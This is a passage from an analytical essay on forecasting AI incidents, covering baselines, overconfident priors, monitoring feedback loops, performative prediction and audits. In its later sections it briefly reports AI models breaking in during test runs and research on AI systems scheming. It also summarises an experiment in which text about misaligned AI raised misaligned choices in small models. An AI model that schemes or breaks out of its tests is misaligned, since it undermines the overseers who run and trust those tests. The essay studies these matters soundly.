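Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their formula assumes the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation, and that this may not have been true of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. A more basic problem is that they set the actual loss equal to the expected loss, and so conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. A failure with a one in 1,000 chance of happening would have cost just as much once it happened, so we can't infer the rate from a single loss.

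Assuming independence can also make a range too wide. Mengesha and colleagues sampled harm and exposure independently, although an error in exposure affects both totals and cancels out in harm per conversation. If the factor of 2 uncertainty in harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure, the share of undesired replies is uncertain by a factor of about 1.75. The same method then gives weights of about 80% for mitigating, 15% for unclassifiable and 5% for escalating. If OpenAI's figures represent the other chatbots, the evidence for improvement is stronger than the published weights indicate.

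Touzet and colleagues suggest two tools for modelling related factors. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link. A copula is a function that describes how factors move together, separately from each factor's own distribution. Both require the analyst to estimate the dependence, usually from little data. Often the analyst need only run the simulation with no correlation and again with a strong one, and report both ranges if they differ much.

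### A forecast of AI incidents through 2030

Uncertainty about the baseline is hard to carry through an entire forecast, as one public example shows. The forecast, which began at an AI forecasting hackathon, predicts that yearly AI incidents will rise 6-fold to 11-fold within five years. It uses the AI Incident Database and sorts the entries into MIT's risk categories. The team published its code and acknowledged many of the forecast's limitations.

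The model is a Poisson regression in which the expected count grows by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the growth rate can change in 2021. Recent years get more weight. The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, about 44% a year, with a 90% interval for 2030 of roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

The headline depends on an inconsistent baseline. The team divided the 2030 interval by 215, which it described as the count for 2025, but its table gives 215 for 2024 and 302 for 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, later gave 362 for 2025.

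| Starting count | Rise to 1,250 | Rise to 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 215 (recorded for 2024) | 5.8-fold | 11.6-fold |
| 302 (forecast for 2025) | 4.1-fold | 8.3-fold |
| 362 (later recorded for 2025) | 3.5-fold | 6.9-fold |

The team had only part of 2025 to work with, so it divided the count so far by the share of a year's incidents that had usually occurred by that month. The team noted that this corrects for the missing months but not for incidents that had already happened and had no entry yet. The recorded total for 2025 was 362, 20% higher than the forecast. Applying the model's growth to 362 gives about 2,280 incidents in 2030, close to the top of the forecast interval.

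### How much the backtest proves

In a backtest, a forecaster hides the latest data, predicts them from earlier data and compares the predictions with the hidden data. The team did this for three years of data and compared its model with a naive method, which scaled the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model | Naive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 95 or 101 |
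| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The table gives two values for 2022 because the team's published average error can be used to work out the size of the 2022 miss but not its direction. The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the naive method, but the naive method was closer in two of the three years. The model had the lower average because the naive method missed by 55 in 2024.

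A three-year average is a weak benchmark for a fast-growing series because it lags behind. A slightly better simple method is to repeat the previous year's percentage growth. This would have predicted 149 × 149/98 = 227 for 2024, an error of 12 compared with the model's 11. For 2025 it gives 310, a little closer to 362 than the model's 302. Booth (2026) reported similar growth in TIME, with incidents rising 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

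The intervals have been tested less than their 100% success rate suggests. The team adjusted a setting for growth uncertainty until all three recorded counts fell inside their 90% intervals. With a slightly lower setting, the 2023 count fell outside its interval. The team therefore used the same three years to tune the intervals and to test them. Even without tuning, three successes would be weak evidence, because intervals that contain the truth only 60% of the time would succeed three times in a row 22% of the time.

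The backtest also tested forecasts only one year ahead, while the headline forecast is for five years ahead. The reported average width of the one-year intervals is 1.68 in relative terms. If that means width divided by the forecast, the equivalent figure for the 2030 interval is 0.66. Uncertainty should grow further into the future, so the 2030 interval is probably too narrow.

Because the database keeps adding incidents to past years, a forecaster at the start of 2022 would also have seen fewer incidents for 2021 than the backtest used. The database has kept weekly snapshots since March 2021, so a fairer test would use the data as they stood on each forecast date. The team proposed using those snapshots to estimate reporting delays. The backtest did not test the part-year adjustment, which set the baseline for 2025, because the adjustment was switched off.

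### Uncertainties missing from the intervals

The team's simulation covers errors in the fitted trend, extra variation in growth and changes in the mix of incidents, but it assumes that reporting stays as intense as before. The team warns that one person compiled half of the database's reports, yet the forecast intervals don't account for the possibility that this person stops. They also don't account for new reporting laws or changes in what editors count as an incident. The model cannot predict a fall in the total in the first forecast year, or a fall in any category at all.

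A forecaster could add a factor for changes in the share of incidents that reach the database. Suppose they are 95% confident that this share will at most double or halve by 2030. If the error in this factor is independent of the other errors, the 90% interval widens from 1,250–2,500 to about 900–3,500. The wider interval is still for the number of recorded incidents, which doesn't measure harm directly.

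### The forecast against counts from 2026

The model's median for 2026 is 438 incidents. Counts of new database entries provide a rough check. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025. His February 2026 roundup listed 108 for November to January, and his August 2026 roundup listed 148 for May to July. Because the database numbers its entries in order, the gap between those two roundups implies 109 entries for February to April, the quarter covered by his May 2026 roundup.

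The database therefore gained 257 entries from February to July 2026, an annual pace of 514, which is 17% above the forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the roundups count entries by the date they were added, not the date of the event. So far the forecast looks somewhat low, mainly because its starting figure was too low. Growth of 44% from the 362 incidents recorded for 2025 would give about 520, close to the observed pace.

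However, the quarterly counts barely changed for three quarters and then jumped by more than a third, to 148, rather than growing steadily. If entries arrived independently at the earlier pace of about 106 a quarter, 148 would be four standard deviations above the average, so chance alone is a poor explanation. More harm, more use of AI, a cleared backlog or one very active contributor could each have caused the jump.

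The choice of database matters more than any of these errors. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300 a month. At 300 a month, the OECD count would be 3,600 a year, above the top of the hackathon forecast for 2030. The OECD also notes that although incidents seem to be getting more attention, they have fallen as a share of all AI news.

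## When a fixed baseline makes a forecast confirm itself

Later incident counts can test a forecast only if the forecaster lets them change the estimate and the forecast didn't influence the counts. A forecaster may trust an old baseline so much that new incidents hardly change it. A company may search for incidents mainly where it expects to find them. People who hear a forecast may act on it and change how many incidents occur. In all these cases, a wrong baseline can last for years while the data appear to support it.

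### A prior that absorbs contrary data

Suppose two forecasters both expect a company to have two incidents a year. The first gives that estimate the weight of 100 years of data, and the second gives it the weight of one year. The company then has ten incidents in one year. Under the gamma-Poisson formula, the first forecaster's estimate becomes (200 + 10)/(100 + 1) = 2.08, while the second's becomes (2 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 6. The table shows how the two estimates change if every later year also has ten incidents.

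| Years with ten incidents | Estimate with 100 years' weight | Estimate with one year's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 8.67 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 9.62 |

The forecaster with the heavy prior would need 100 such years to reach an estimate of six. Meanwhile, the published estimates barely change from year to year, and readers can easily mistake this for evidence that the baseline is well supported.

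The updating formula can't expose this problem, because it takes the prior's weight as given. A predictive check can. The forecaster works out how probable the observed count was under the forecast. At a rate of 2 a year, the chance of ten or more incidents is

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2⁹/9!) = 0.005%

or about one year in 21,500. With the lighter prior, which allows for higher rates, the chance is 0.6%, or one year in 170. Both forecasters should be surprised, but after an event that improbable, the first has much better reason to doubt the assumptions than to raise the estimate by 0.08.

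A failed check doesn't identify which assumption was wrong. The rate may have risen, or it may never have been two. If one faulty update caused nine of the ten incidents, there were only two separate causes that year, and the mistake was to treat the incidents as independent. If the company bought better monitoring software, it may have recorded incidents that it used to miss. The forecaster should look into these explanations before choosing a new rate.

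### Why a base rate is still a good place to start

This doesn't justify ignoring base rates and believing the latest count. Suppose a company has many products whose true incident rates average two a year but vary as widely as the lighter prior implies. It wants to estimate each product's rate from one year of data.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Give every product the overall average of two | 2 |
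| Use each product's own count | 2 |
| Combine the two with the gamma-Poisson formula | 1 |

Combining them halves the error because a very high count usually reflects bad luck as well as high risk. Products with ten incidents in a year have an average true rate of six a year, so a forecast of ten for the next year will usually be too high.

Forecasting research supports starting from a base rate, though few of the examples are close to AI. Kahneman and Lovallo's curriculum team would have forecast better by starting from the record of similar teams. In the Active Site trial, superforecasters estimated the success rate without AI much more accurately than virologists did, but the published medians don't show how either group reached its answer, so the result is only suggestive. A starting figure can also be out of date, as it was in the spring 2026 survey on time horizons.

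Anchoring on a base rate means starting from it and giving it as much weight as the evidence behind it deserves. A weight of 100 years could be reasonable if 50 comparable companies had kept good records for two years each, but not if the base rate is one expert's guess. A forecaster who anchors can say in advance how far ten incidents would move the estimate. A forecaster is refusing to update if the evidence behind the base rate is thin and no plausible number of incidents would move the estimate much.

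### When monitoring follows the forecast

A forecaster who updates correctly can still go wrong if people use the forecast to decide where to look for incidents. Suppose a company expects 80% of its incidents to be privacy breaches and 20% to be financial losses, and divides its monitoring in the same proportions. Suppose also that 100 of each occur, and that this monitoring detects 80% of the privacy breaches and 20% of the financial losses. The company then records 80 privacy breaches and 20 financial losses, the same split it predicted.

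Every recorded incident is real, and the company won't find its mistake by collecting more data. After ten years it will have 800 records of one kind and 200 of the other, still a ratio of four to one. To find the mistake, it has to compare the records with the effort spent finding each kind. Dividing each yearly count by its share of the effort gives 100 for both kinds (80 ÷ 0.8 and 20 ÷ 0.2).

Monitoring can also exaggerate a small difference. Suppose 110 privacy breaches and 100 financial losses actually occur each year. The company starts with an even split and then divides each year's monitoring according to the previous year's records. The ratio of privacy monitoring to financial monitoring grows by a factor of 1.1 every year. Privacy breaches get 72% of the monitoring after ten years and 92% after 25, although they make up only 52% of incidents.

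*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem for software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. It modelled the process as an urn in which red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The aim is to give each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

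If crime is equally common in both areas, the urn's long-run composition is random, with probabilities that depend only on the balls it started with. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The two busiest areas in the team's data from Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 past records. If the urn started with those numbers, the first area would keep roughly 62% of patrols indefinitely, even if the areas had identical crime rates.

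If crime rates differ, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, B should get 52% of patrols, but its share instead approaches 100%. This convergence can be very slow. Ignoring random variation, an urn that started with one ball of each colour would need about 35 billion recorded crimes before B's share reached 90%. The team's simulations used larger differences in crime rates and let old records expire, and patrols converged on the area with more crime within 1,000 days.

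Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the team's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52.4%. Of the two busiest Oakland areas, the busier gets about 60% instead of 56.7%. These results assume that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which Ensign and colleagues doubt happens in practice.

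Their correction is to discard records in proportion to how often the police visit. After finding a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If 90% of the balls are red, this drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. The chance of adding a record for each area is then

- for A: share of A × crime rate in A × share of B
- for B: share of B × crime rate in B × share of A

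Dividing one chance by the other cancels the shares and leaves the ratio of the crime rates. The correction applies only to crimes that officers discover, because in the model, residents' reports don't depend on patrols. In the company's case, the correction would keep 20% of the 80 privacy breaches and 80% of the 20 financial losses, or 16 of each.

Dividing each category's count by its share of monitoring serves the same purpose without discarding any records. But neither method works for a category that nobody monitors, and both are unreliable for one that is barely monitored. If a category gets 1% of the monitoring, each recorded incident counts as 100.

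The team also tested its correction on PredPol, a commercial policing program, by simulating a year of patrols 300 times. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right level. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right level. The team warns that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't track the true rates.

AI incident records have similar weaknesses. Anthropic, for example, began searching its old test runs for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. If nobody searches as hard for other kinds of misbehaviour, break-ins will look like the main problem whether or not they are. A widely publicised forecast of one kind of harm could also lead outsiders to report more of it. Mengesha and colleagues list "fashionable domains" among the features that make an incident more likely to reach a public database,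 and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that greater public attention to AI raises the number of reports.

### When people act on the forecast

Forecasts can change the number of real incidents as well as the number recorded. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

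Ordinary machine learning measures a model's errors on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions, and the relevant error is

performative risk = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model back. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares this stability to an echo chamber, because the data give no reason to change the model even if another would do better.

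Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a simple formula for forecasts that pull events towards themselves:

probability of the event = αf + (1 − α)p

Here p is the probability without the forecast, f is the published forecast, and α is the strength of its influence, from 0 to 1. Suppose that criminals have a 10% chance of attacking a certain kind of AI agent this year. A security firm publishes a forecast of 50%, which draws their attention to it. If α is 0.6, the probability becomes

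0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the firm made 100 forecasts like this, about 34 attacks would follow. The 50% forecast would look 16 percentage points too high, although it was 40 points too high before the firm published it. A rival who had forecast 10% would look badly wrong, even though 10% was correct until then.

In this model the error doesn't last if the firm keeps updating. If it publishes 34% next year, the probability falls to 24%, then to 19% the year after, and eventually back to 10%. The forecast confirms itself completely only if α is 1 or the forecast's effect is permanent. If the criminals have built tools for attacking these agents, for example, the underlying risk may rise to 34%, and a forecast of 34% will then be right.

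Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make the problem worse. A proper scoring rule normally gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. Chan proves that this fails when forecasts influence the outcome, unless the underlying probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Under the common quadratic score, a firm that forecast 10% in this example would have an expected penalty of 0.09. Forecasting zero would lower the probability of an attack to 4% and the expected penalty to 0.04. Understating the risk is harmless here because it reduces attacks. In Chan's other model, confident forecasts push the probability towards 50%, and the forecaster gains by overstating a small risk. Chan suggests a fixed fee combined with audits that penalise misreporting, but an auditor would need some idea of the true probability.

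A model's accuracy can also hide the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life, so it uses a model to select those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model becomes better at distinguishing patients who die sooner from those who live longer. An AI company could make the same mistake if it took safety staff off a product because it expected the product to fail anyway.

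The team also proved that if a model's probabilities match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and is useless for deciding on treatment. The proof covers a simplified case with two patient groups and one treatment, but incident forecasts are similar. If a company spends heavily on prevention because of a forecast and the forecast still comes true, the prevention probably didn't work.

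### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Successful prevention makes a forecast look wrong. Suppose a company forecasts 12 incidents, adds permission checks that prevent nine of them, and records three. The forecast now looks four times too high, although it correctly described what would have happened without the checks. If the company concludes that it exaggerated the risk and removes the checks, it should expect 12 incidents again.

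*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction. It explains that a model retrained on outcomes it helped to cause will overestimate risk, while one retrained on outcomes it helped to prevent will underestimate it. It also notes that people may lose trust in pandemic forecasts when precautions succeed. Similarly, if no attack occurs with OpenAI's biological safeguards in place, we can't tell from that alone whether the safeguards worked or the risk was small.

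A forecaster might try to allow for the response in advance. Suppose the risk of a serious incident is 40% without precautions, and the company takes more precautions the higher the published forecast, so that

probability = 0.4 × (1 − f)

Publishing 40% brings the risk down to 24%. The forecast that comes true satisfies f = 0.4 × (1 − f), which gives about 29%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that economists proved in the 1950s that such a forecast always exists, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, without jumps. But in this example the company is safer if it publishes the inaccurate 40% than the accurate 29%. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves more generally that accurate prediction of social events is always possible by a statistical standard, however strongly the predictions affect them, but that accurate predictions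 are often undesirable.

Sudden responses cause a different problem. Suppose a company takes full precautions if the forecast is above 50% and none if it is below, and that an incident is certain without precautions and impossible with them. Any forecast above or below 50% will then be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this structure in which a forecaster who re-estimates from the latest result alternates between 0% and 100% forever. Capability thresholds can produce a milder version of this problem, because a developer adds many safeguards at once when it decides that a model has crossed one.

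### The evidence from AI

The most direct evidence for these effects comes from theory and from simulations of policing. Ensign and colleagues used real Oakland records, but they didn't observe a police force following the software's advice. Fybish and Susnjak also cite medical research in which predictions of death affected resuscitation decisions and therefore survival.

No known study tests whether a forecast of AI incidents changed the incidents or the record of them. Sidhu and colleagues describe AI incident analysis as "nascent" and list the choice of forecasting methods as an open problem, so the lack of such a study isn't surprising. Without one, nobody knows how large α is for AI incidents, or even whether forecasts raise or lower the risk on balance.

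The most closely related experiment tested what AI models learn from writing about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on different mixtures of text, then gave them scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what people want from a safe AI system. The scenarios drew on blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, a published scenario of how AI might develop.

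| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The team concludes that predictions of bad behaviour can help cause it. The evidence that more alarming text makes models worse is fairly weak. Adding such text raised misaligned choices by only six points on the scenarios it covered and had no effect on the others. After further training in safety and helpfulness, the model trained on the extra alarming documents chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Positive examples had a much larger effect, which persisted after the further training. The experiment tested small models on set questions, so it doesn't show that forecasts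 cause incidents in real use.

### Keeping a forecast open to correction

A company's best protection against monitoring that follows the forecast is a source of incident reports that the forecast doesn't direct. Customers, outside researchers and other companies can all report problems in categories that the company hardly monitors. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes searching publicly available material (open-source intelligence) for cases in which AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue their own aims. The paper argues that databases built on news reports favour novel and emotional stories and miss technical cases in which nobody dies. But a separate source helps only if the forecast doesn't influence it too, and a famous forecast may influence what people post online as much as what journalists cover.

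Random audits don't depend on anyone's attention. In the urn model, an officer who visited areas at random would eventually learn the true crime rates. Suppose the company with 100 privacy breaches and 100 financial losses has 10,000 sessions in each category and reviews 1,000 from each at random. It should find about ten incidents of each kind. If privacy breaches were really four times as common, a split this even would have only about a 0.3% chance of occurring. A fairly small audit can therefore provide strong evidence against the 80 to 20 split.

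Random audits are much less useful for very rare incidents, since reviewing 1,000 sessions will almost never turn up an event that happens once in a million sessions. The company can look for near misses instead, such as a forbidden action that a safeguard blocked. Srivastava and Sah point out that aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

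If a company has two overlapping sources, it can use capture-recapture to estimate how many incidents both missed.

| | Privacy breaches | Financial losses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the company | 80 | 20 |
| Reported by customers | 10 | 10 |
| In both sources | 8 | 2 |
| Estimated total | 80 × 10 ÷ 8 = 100 | 20 × 10 ÷ 2 = 100 |

The estimate for financial losses is fragile because it depends on an overlap of two. It would be 200 with an overlap of one and 67 with an overlap of three. The method also requires the two sources to be independent.

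Srivastava and Sah suggest another check, called the E-value, for judging whether a hidden cause could explain a difference in an incident database. For a ratio R between two rates, the hidden cause would have to be linked to both the exposure and the outcome by a factor of at least

R + √(R × (R − 1))

For the recorded ratio of 80 to 20, R is 4 and the E-value is about 7.5. The E-value tests for hidden causes of harm, not for differences in detection. A fourfold difference in detection is enough to produce the whole 80 to 20 split, so the company should compare its monitoring effort before it treats the E-value as reassuring.

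A forecaster can guard against an overconfident prior by deciding in advance which results will lead to a fresh estimate. One possible rule is to start again if a year's count had less than a 1% chance under the forecast. That means seven or more incidents for a forecaster who is sure the rate is two a year, and ten or more for the one with the lighter prior. The rule should also cover surprisingly low counts. At two incidents a year, three years in a row with none would have a 0.25% chance.

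Twelve independent monthly checks of these triggers, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, give about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The forecaster should also re-estimate the baseline after any large change in what the numbers measure, such as a new reporting law, new monitoring software, or a control group that has begun to use AI, even if the count looks normal. Writing the triggers down before the data arrive makes it harder to explain away a year that doesn't fit the forecast.

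If people are likely to act on a forecast, the forecaster should say which response the forecast assumes. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, recommend predicting the outcome under a stated decision, such as what a defendant would do if released, because that prediction doesn't become wrong when decisions change. The company with the permission checks could have published one forecast of 12 incidents without the checks and another of three with them. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked for the risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards.

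The company either adds the checks or doesn't, so it can directly test only one of its two forecasts. It could instead leave the checks off a small random share of sessions and compare the results. Fybish and Susnjak discuss this approach for hospitals and warn that it means withholding a recommended treatment from some patients. A company could reasonably run sessions without the checks if the worst outcome were a small refund, but not if it were an intrusion into someone else's network. For dangerous incidents, it would do better to repeat the tasks in a sealed test environment, with and without the checks, though the results may not match real use exactly.
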